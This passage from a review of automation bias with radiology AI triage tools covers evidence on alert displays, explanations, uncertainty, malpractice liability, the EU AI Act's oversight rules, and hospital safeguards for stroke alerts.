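*Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (Ginat, 2021) examines visible flags at a Chicago academic hospital that used Aidoc's triage software, which moved flagged scans up the list, sent a notification and flashed an alert on the radiologist's screen. The software flagged 1,829 of 8,723 scans, and about 15% of the flags were false. Among outpatients, flagged scans waited an average of 70 minutes before a radiologist opened them, compared with 674 minutes for unflagged scans. The difference was much smaller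 for inpatients (352 and 390 minutes), and the difference for emergency patients (72 and 85 minutes) could be due to chance.

Both studies compared flagged scans with unflagged ones, so neither shows how long the flagged scans would have waited without the software. The difference in waiting time was very large for routine scans at Geisinger and for outpatients in Chicago. It was small for Chicago's inpatients, even though their unflagged scans waited more than six hours on average, so a long queue doesn't guarantee a large saving. The Geisinger result suggests that moving a scan up the list can save a lot of time even if the radiologist doesn't know why it moved.

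Neither study tested whether seeing a flag changes what radiologists report. Ginat also treated the final report as correct, so any false alert a radiologist accepted would count as a true one. The closest evidence is still from Savage and colleagues, who found that after a hospital introduced pop-up alerts, its radiologists reported slightly more bleeds that were not there. Radiologists know that flagged scans come first, and Agarwal and colleagues write that the long-term effect of this is unknown.

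Hiding the flag doesn't protect patients whose bleeds the software misses. The software missed 30% of bleeds at Geisinger (26 of 86) and 12% in Chicago (205 of 1,760). The review gives the Geisinger figure as 7.5%, but that is a share of all scans, so it can't be compared directly with the review's 11.6% for Chicago, which is a share of scans with a bleed. Neither study measured how much longer the patients with missed bleeds waited because other scans had moved ahead of theirs.

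A hospital could also reorder the list without showing the software's result, then reveal it only if it disagrees with the radiologist's report. At Geisinger, this would have meant rereading about nine scans for each probable bleed that the radiologist had missed. The figure would have been about 157 in another study, of 5,965 scans, that Agarwal and colleagues review. The disagreement would also appear only after the report, which is too late for a clinician who has already acted.

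Arbabshirani and colleagues designed their system for outpatients because neurosurgeons often act on emergency head CTs before the radiologist has interpreted them, whereas family doctors wait for the report. Silently reordering the radiologist's worklist suits decisions that wait for a report, but many stroke decisions are made before the report is ready.

### Preview images

In Chicago, the alert on the radiologist's screen linked to selected images of the suspected bleed. Ginat argues that these images helped radiologists judge quickly whether a flag was correct, and that a radiologist might postpone reading a flagged scan if the images showed only a small bleed or an artefact.

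Preview images could help radiologists catch false alerts, but nobody measured how often radiologists judged the previews correctly. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses a preview as an artefact could leave a bleeding patient in the queue. The software also chooses the images, so they indicate the suspected location almost as clearly as a mark would. Viz.ai's phone app shows the whole angiogram, so the specialist does more of the searching, but on a small screen and at lower image quality.

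### Boxes and heatmaps

The best experiment on how much a box adds to a yes-or-no result used a simulated diagnostic aid for chest X-rays. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, four times between September 2020 and January 2022, with at least a month between sessions. For each X-ray, they decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT.

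The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of the image, and the experimenter read the result aloud. The radiologists thought the results came from real software, but the researchers had chosen them and made 12 of the 90 wrong.

In two of the three AI sessions, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. In the other, they said it would be deleted. In one of the sessions where the result was kept, a box also outlined the suspicious area on every X-ray labelled abnormal.

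| | No AI | Result kept, no box | Result deleted, no box | Result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers, on 4 X-rays wrongly labelled normal | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Unnecessary follow-up, on 8 X-rays wrongly labelled abnormal | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

When the result was kept and the AI showed only a single word, with no box to mark a location, it still changed clinicians' decisions, with an over-reliance effect of about 30 percentage points for missed cancers and 35 for unnecessary follow-up.

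When the display added a box to X-rays that the AI labelled abnormal, radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers that the AI had also missed, compared with 33.0% without the boxes (p = 0.04). This is surprising because the X-rays with those cancers had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other X-rays saved effort and left the radiologists more attention for these. But the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read every X-ray three times, so practice could also explain the improvement. The boxes' effect on unnecessary follow-up could be due to chance.

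Radiologists also recommended unnecessary follow-up slightly less often when they believed the AI's result would be deleted (p = 0.03). The researchers think people are less willing to disagree with the AI when there is a record of the disagreement.

All these figures come from only five radiologists, after the researchers excluded a sixth who doubted the cover story. Each session included 20 readings of X-rays wrongly labelled normal and 40 of X-rays wrongly labelled abnormal. The radiologists had no patient histories, and a follow-up CT is easy to recommend. Even without AI, they recommended one in about half of their readings of the eight healthy patients whom the AI later labelled abnormal.

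A larger experiment, run in 2022 and published in 2024, compared a box with another kind of explanation. The participants were 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each looked at eight chest X-rays and then saw advice from a simulated AI, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. One group saw a box around the area the advice was based on. This is called a local explanation because it concerns that particular image. The other group saw the X-ray next to a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. This is called a global explanation because it illustrates how the software makes that diagnosis in general.

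When the advice was right, physicians diagnosed 92.8% of cases correctly with the box and 85.3% with the typical example. When it was wrong, they diagnosed 23.6% correctly with the box and 26.1% with the typical example, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians also agreed with the advice faster when it came with a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. The box therefore made right advice more useful, but there is no sign that it helped physicians reject wrong advice.

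One of the eight X-rays was normal, but some physicians received advice that it showed pneumonia. This was the experiment's closest equivalent to a false alert. Among these physicians, 6 of the 28 who saw a box rejected the advice and gave the right answer, compared with 11 of the 28 who saw a typical example. With so few physicians, this difference could also be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that boxes help physicians recognize false alerts. The experiment can't measure over-reliance directly because nobody recorded a diagnosis without advice. It also reused cases and advice from the 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, so their results aren't fully independent.

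Regulators have encouraged explanations, hoping that clinicians will use them to notice when a model is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with a systematically biased model, one that kept making the same kind of mistake. Such a model might diagnose pneumonia in almost every patient above a certain age.

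The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read written cases with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Without explanations | With image explanations |
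|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so more than a third of the loss would remain even at the favourable end. One likely reason is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the result, but the clinician still has to know whether those were the right parts.

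Some later results are more favourable. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, a 2024 experiment, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with an AI that explained its output and 79.1% with one that didn't. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the improvement must have come from specificity, which works out to about nine percentage points higher with explanations. The explanations may have helped radiologists reject false findings, but the averages don't separate cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong.

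Adding an explanation to an AI prediction doesn't always improve accuracy much. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (16%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRIs with an accuracy of 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

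There is fairly good evidence that marking the image helps clinicians use correct output, but only weak and mixed evidence that it helps them reject wrong output.

### Probability scores and uncertainty

A score of 70% doesn't show the clinician what to look for on the scan. She can compare it with the patient's symptoms and her threshold for acting, but only if the software is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of patients with that score have the condition.

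The experiment with 220 physicians also showed the AI's confidence as a percentage. The researchers picked this number at random between 65% and 94%, so it was unrelated to whether the advice was right. It had no significant effect on physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses. But when the advice was right, non-radiologists benefited from a box only if the stated confidence was high. The number may have influenced them, but the boxes were also more precise when it was high, which could also explain the difference.

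For stroke, the Korean study of JLK-LVO tested the software's probability bands but not how clinicians used them. *CATalyze-AI* observed clinicians and found that the ratings made little difference to how fast they decided.

A newer approach is to show when the software's output is unreliable. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography study presented at the Radiological Society of North America's 2026 conference. The software placed each mammogram in one of three zones. Positive results were reliable in the "rule-in" zone, as were negative results in the "rule-out" zone. In the uncertain zone, the software advised radiologists to rely on their own assessment.

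| | Reading without AI | Standard AI | AI with uncertainty zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

The comparison with unaided reading suggests that clinicians took part and the software wasn't tested alone. Hall doesn't say how many readers or mammograms the study included, and Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said larger reader studies are needed. Specificity, positive predictive value and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three conditions.

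The unaided readers' negative predictive value was so low that roughly half of the mammograms must have shown cancer, far more than in real screening. The reported results also don't separate out the cases in which the software was wrong. Those cases matter because the zones can reduce over-reliance only if most of the software's errors fall in the uncertain zone. A radiologist who has learned to trust the rule-out zone might be more likely to miss a cancer placed there than with standard AI.

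Hospitals could also tell clinicians how often a tool is wrong. Bernstein and colleagues truthfully told their radiologists before each AI session that the system's area under the curve was above 0.85. The radiologists still followed many of its errors, so a general statement about accuracy is not enough, though the experiment did not test whether they would have done worse without it. A local figure such as "one in five of these alerts is right" would be easier to use than an area under the curve. Scaringi and colleagues recommended giving users figures of this kind, but the effect of such figures on reliance seems to be untested.

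### Written explanations

A written explanation gives clinicians the most to check, if they have the skill to check it. If the text reports a blockage in the first segment of the left middle cerebral artery, a neuroradiologist can go straight to that segment. An emergency doctor who can't find that segment on an angiogram has to decide whether to believe a more detailed claim without being able to check it.

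In the experiment with 220 physicians, the advice included written findings as well as a diagnosis. When the advice was wrong, physicians got the diagnosis right only about a quarter of the time, so having specific statements to compare with the X-ray didn't reliably protect them. The experiment had no version that gave the diagnosis alone, so it can't show whether the written findings helped.

Clinicians may also trust an explanation for reasons that have little to do with whether it helps them find errors. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of software for judging how far a cancer has spread, radiologists trusted explanations most when they resembled clinical reasoning, but those explanations also took more mental effort to use. Another type helped radiologists find errors about individual lesions but didn't give them enough information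 to judge the reasoning behind the overall stage. These findings come from interviews, so they describe radiologists' opinions of the explanations rather than how many errors the radiologists caught. In an emergency, the extra effort could lead a clinician to read only the conclusion.

### Phone alerts that show no location

Bernstein and colleagues showed radiologists a one-word result without a box, which is the closest match of any display tested to a phone alert that doesn't mark the suspected clot. They found that such a result can mislead radiologists, and this probably applies to phone alerts too. The finding also weakens the argument that a triage-only tool avoids automation bias by leaving out the location.

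The size of the effect doesn't carry over to stroke alerts. A neurologist usually knows the patient's symptoms, which the radiologists in the experiment did not. The simulated AI was also right on about 84% of the X-rays it labelled abnormal, compared with 61% of the alerts in Charlotte, so stroke specialists may have learned to be more suspicious. But the alert often reaches them before they have seen the scan, and they may have only a phone to view the scan on.

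The increase in missed cancers is harder to apply to triage tools. The radiologists saw and heard the word "normal", whereas many triage tools send no message when they find nothing, and silence is probably less persuasive. The finding applies better to products that rate every scan, such as the one in Catalonia, where neurologists could see a low rating for a patient who did have an occlusion.

Keeping the AI's result on file may also have an effect with triage alerts. If the alert goes to a group chat, the whole team can see when the neurologist disagrees with it. But the effect was small in the experiment, and no patient's care or radiologist's career depended on the answers.

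Results on boxes and heatmaps have little relevance to alerts that have neither, but they are more relevant to whether manufacturers should add these features. A box would probably help a specialist find a real clot faster, but the results from Jabbour and colleagues give little reason to expect a heatmap to stop her from accepting a false alert.

Silent reordering has no exact equivalent on a phone, because a notification has to interrupt someone. A hospital could come close by sending the same neutral message, such as "angiogram needs urgent review", both for scans that the software flags and for scans that colleagues want read quickly. Much like the radiologists at Geisinger, the specialist would then know that the scan was urgent but not whether software had suspected an occlusion.

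Showing uncertainty may be the most promising change for phone alerts, because it doesn't require a location. An alert marked as uncertain could prompt the neurologist to open the scan before she calls anyone. This could prevent some unnecessary calls and transfers if the software marked most false alerts from narrowed arteries as uncertain. But if it marked them as reliable, neurologists would have even more reason to believe them.

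## Legal liability and safeguards in hospitals

A radiologist who dismisses an alert may leave a permanent record of the disagreement. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals keep AI findings on archived images. If the alert was right and the patient sues, the patient's lawyer can show that software found what the radiologist missed. Accepting a false alert seems less risky, because it often leads only to another scan or an unnecessary trip. An unsure radiologist therefore has a legal reason to agree with the software.

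In Del Gaizo and colleagues' survey of 65 Veterans Affairs radiologists, 21 (32%) said they felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the AI. One wrote that the AI could "frame" them. Almost none of the 65 trusted the software when it contradicted them, so legal worries could affect reports by radiologists who think the alert is wrong. For example, they might write that they can't exclude a small bleed and recommend a second scan.

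### How mock jurors judge disagreement with AI

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in NEJM AI, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits. One was over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. The table shows the results for the bleed.

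| What the jurors learned about AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors judged a radiologist much more harshly for missing a bleed that the AI had found than for missing one without AI. When the AI had missed the bleed too, they were no harsher than without AI, and perhaps slightly more lenient. Jurors who were told the AI's error rates were also more lenient towards radiologists who had disagreed with it. A hospital that measures how often its alerts are false may therefore be better able to defend a radiologist who dismissed one.

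A follow-up experiment tested whether the order of reading matters. Penn State, whose researchers took part, announced its publication in Nature Health in March 2026. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case, in which a 50-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with stroke symptoms. The AI flags the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The treating doctor then gives a clot-dissolving drug, which worsens the bleeding and causes irreversible brain damage.

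Researchers randomly assigned 282 participants to one of two versions of a patient's case against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. Before the case, participants learned that radiologists must use the care and skill ordinarily used in their field. After a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, in effect finding that the radiologist had breached that duty. After two readings, 74 of 140 (53%) did. The difference calculated from these counts is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33).

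The 53% is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when jurors heard nothing about AI, so reading the scan before consulting the AI may remove most of the legal penalty for disagreeing with it. In AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, the researchers suggest that jurors reward a deliberate process, and that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. Deference doesn't explain the result well, because the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions. It seems more likely that jurors saw two readings as more careful.

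Only modest evidence supports an independent first reading as protection against diagnostic errors, so a hospital that adopts it for legal reasons may get less clinical benefit than it expects.

Neither experiment had jurors judge a radiologist who had accepted a false alert. A false report of a bleed could lead a doctor to withhold the clot-dissolving drug from a patient who needed it, and that patient might sue too. The results therefore show how people judge a clinician who wrongly dismisses an alert, but not whether fear of wrongly accepting one makes clinicians more likely to dismiss alerts. Both cases also concerned radiologists, and jurors might judge a stroke neurologist or an emergency doctor differently.

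75% of mock jurors siding with the patient doesn't mean that patients would win 75% of trials, because mock jurors decide alone, whereas a real jury hears opposing experts and deliberates. Many claims also end before a jury hears them. Real trials may be harsher on radiologists in one respect. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it, it is hard to convince them that missing it was excusable. The experiments also can't show whether AI makes patients more likely to sue, or how much radiologists change their reports to avoid lawsuits.

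German courts decide malpractice cases without juries and appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions are often decisive. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeated a US experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) with German physicians as well as German and US adults. In 2023 and 2024, participants read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy and rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

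| Dose the doctor gave | Had the AI recommended it? | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Yes | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | No | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In one experiment, US adults rated the same dose about 0.4 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. Among German physicians, the AI's support made a clear difference only for the non-standard dose, raising its rating by about 0.8 points. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law doesn't necessarily discourage doctors from using AI. But the results also suggest that doctors may be legally safer if they agree with it. The experiment involved treatment advice, so it is only indirect evidence about triage alerts.

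### The EU's oversight duty

The EU AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias in Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers, which for medical software means the manufacturers, must supply a system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to their own automation bias and override the output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

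These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, applies them from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by EU product-safety laws, including the medical device rules. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* confirms that this date applies to most AI-enabled medical devices. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley (2026).

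Many triage tools may not have to meet the high-risk requirements even after August 2028. A manufacturer that lawfully put a product on the market before that date can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy a stroke tool in 2029 that its manufacturer never had to adapt to Article 14. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, and these may include software for some public hospitals.

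The duties could also change before they apply. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the medical device rules that would free AI devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, although the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* notes that the Commission could add specific requirements later. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that Parliament and the Council refused to make this change through the AI Act amendments. The amendments do let the Commission limit individual requirements for products where the device rules already give equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing (2026) expects lawmakers to settle how the two laws fit together mainly through the revision of the device rules.

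Hospitals already have a related duty, but the 2026 amendments weakened it. They previously had to ensure that staff who use AI understood it sufficiently, whereas now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

Article 14 is also hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) cites it as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing can't easily address. A manufacturer could argue that a warning in the manual makes users aware of automation bias, but awareness alone is unlikely to prevent it. A better test would measure over-reliance itself, but neither the Act nor the recommendations in the FDA's letter to US hospitals set a limit on it.

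### Rules for acting on an alert

Without waiting for regulators, hospitals can adopt a protocol that lists which steps an alert may trigger before a specialist confirms the diagnosis, based on how likely the diagnosis must be to justify each step. The table gives an illustrative protocol for suspected stroke.

| Step | What has to happen first |
|---|---|
| Phone the stroke neurologist | The alert |
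| Call in the thrombectomy team | The alert and matching symptoms, or a look at the images |
| Send the patient to another hospital | A doctor who can read angiograms has opened the images |
| Give a clot-dissolving drug | A qualified doctor has read the plain CT and ruled out a bleed |
| Puncture the artery | The confirming reading |

The protocol addresses commission errors, such as transferring a patient with mild dizziness because of an alert that nobody has checked. It also prevents an omission error if staff follow the rule for clot-dissolving drugs, under which the absence of a haemorrhage alert never counts as a normal scan. The main drawback is inflexibility. A patient with unusual symptoms may need faster treatment than the protocol allows, so doctors need a way to depart from it and record why.

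A written protocol may also change behaviour less than intended. In Catalonia, decision times hardly changed when researchers encouraged neurologists to transfer suitable patients on the basis of a high AI rating alone. Because that protocol encouraged more reliance on the software, the result doesn't show whether doctors would follow a protocol to rely on it less.

A protocol works better if it names the person who must open the images. When an alert goes to a group chat, the emergency doctor may assume that the neurologist has looked, while the neurologist assumes that the radiologist has. Aviation researchers found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, so adding recipients is not a reliable safeguard. The best evidence for requiring someone to look is the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which people who checked less information made more errors when the software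 was wrong. This is only an association, and people who check more may also be more careful in other ways.

The workload this rule creates depends on how often alerts are right. In Charlotte, where 61% of alerts were correct, the named person would open about 1.6 scans for each correct alert, compared with nearly five in the Veterans Affairs service, where 21% were correct. At a small hospital where nobody can read an angiogram, the named person has to be a remote specialist, with a substitute in case the specialist is busy with another patient.

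A deadline for the confirming reading limits how long a false alert can influence care. At UC Irvine, some teams waited far longer than the 22-minute average. The hospital could require a reading within 20 minutes and send the scan to a second radiologist if the first radiologist is unavailable. The protocol should also specify the reader's required qualifications. Otherwise, a resident could meet the deadline while the more reliable reading comes days later.

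Deadlines interrupt radiologists and delay other patients' scans. They could also cause rushed mistakes, since pathologists made larger errors when working against a countdown. There is little reason to expect a deadline to make radiologists less prone to over-reliance. It mainly shortens the time during which the team might act on an error. Setting the deadline by symptoms instead of by the alert would also protect a patient whose occlusion the software missed, because her scan would not wait behind the flagged ones.

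### Feedback, monitoring and training

An emergency doctor who transfers a patient on a false alert may never learn that the artery was open. Feedback on individual cases would correct that. In the Veterans Affairs survey, 13 of the 65 radiologists wanted more feedback or training. At Charlotte's rates, a hospital that does 500 stroke angiograms a year would see about 14 false alerts and 6 missed occlusions in the internal carotid artery or M1. One person could review and circulate these cases in a few hours a month.

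Feedback should include alerts that were right as well as those that were wrong. If the hospital circulated only the software's mistakes, clinicians could go from relying on it too much to relying on it too little. It is still uncertain how much case-by-case feedback changes clinicians' decisions about triage alerts.

Monitoring a hospital's cases helps it estimate how often its alerts are right. Without that estimate, clinicians may rely on a manufacturer's figures from very different patients. A hospital can start monitoring before the software goes live by running it with the results hidden from staff. Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools*, describe a plan for a six-month trial of this kind in Singapore, for software that predicts emergency patients' risk of death. They also point out that if the tool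 is useful, patients miss its benefits during the trial.

A silent trial also avoids a problem that affects later monitoring. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues warn that once staff act on a tool's output, false positives can look like true ones, as when a radiologist's report repeats a false alert. To catch these errors, independent readers would have to reread a sample of scans without seeing the report or the AI result. The sample would have to include scans where the report and the AI agreed, and scans without an alert.

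Small hospitals will struggle to measure positive predictive value (PPV) reliably on their own. At Charlotte's rates, 500 angiograms a year would produce about 36 alerts. Even after 50 alerts, a measured PPV of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Scaringi and colleagues describe a hospital that gave up on its software after 48 patients, which shows how easily a small sample can lead to a hasty decision.

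The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry pools results from many sites. The college has urged the FDA to require participation for any products exempted from premarket review. US radiology practices receive no dedicated payment for this monitoring. Monitoring doesn't reduce over-reliance by itself, but it gives clinicians a realistic probability that an alert is correct, which they can use when deciding whether to act.

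Training on cases that the software got wrong gives clinicians the experience they lack with its mistakes. A stroke team could practise on old local scans, including some where narrowed arteries triggered false alerts and others where the software missed an occlusion. Each clinician would record a reading and a decision, such as whether to request a transfer, before seeing the correct answer. The training takes staff away from patients for an hour or two, and the hospital has to repeat it for new staff and after software updates.

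Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that training doesn't prevent automation bias, and jurors may give a hospital more credit for a training programme than it deserves. Training may still correct false beliefs about the software, and practice with feedback may do more than a lecture. The American College of Radiology wants the FDA to specify what makes device-specific training adequate and how to verify that it works. Hospitals could test their training by measuring clinicians' errors on scans with false alerts before the training and several months after it, using different scans of similar difficulty.

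### The cost in minutes

One objection to these checks is that brain tissue dies while staff carry them out. The alert system in Houston cut the time to treatment by about 11 minutes. If a hospital required four consecutive two-minute checks, every patient with an occlusion would lose most of that gain to protect a smaller number of patients from false alerts.

The objection that checks delay treatment is strong against a rule that requires the same checks before every step, but much weaker if the hospital reserves them for steps that are risky or hard to undo. Staff can phone the neurologist before anyone opens the scan, and the thrombectomy team can travel while she looks at it. Requiring the confirming reading before the arterial puncture would rarely cause a delay, because the report normally arrives well before then. For a transfer, a doctor can request the ambulance at once and check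 the images before it leaves.

At a small hospital at night, the radiologist's report may be an hour away and the remote neurologist may be treating someone else. If a patient can't speak or move her right arm, waiting could do more harm than an unnecessary transfer. The protocol could let the ambulance leave based on the alert and the symptoms, if someone reads the angiogram during the journey and can reach the crew. A patient with mild dizziness should wait for the reading.
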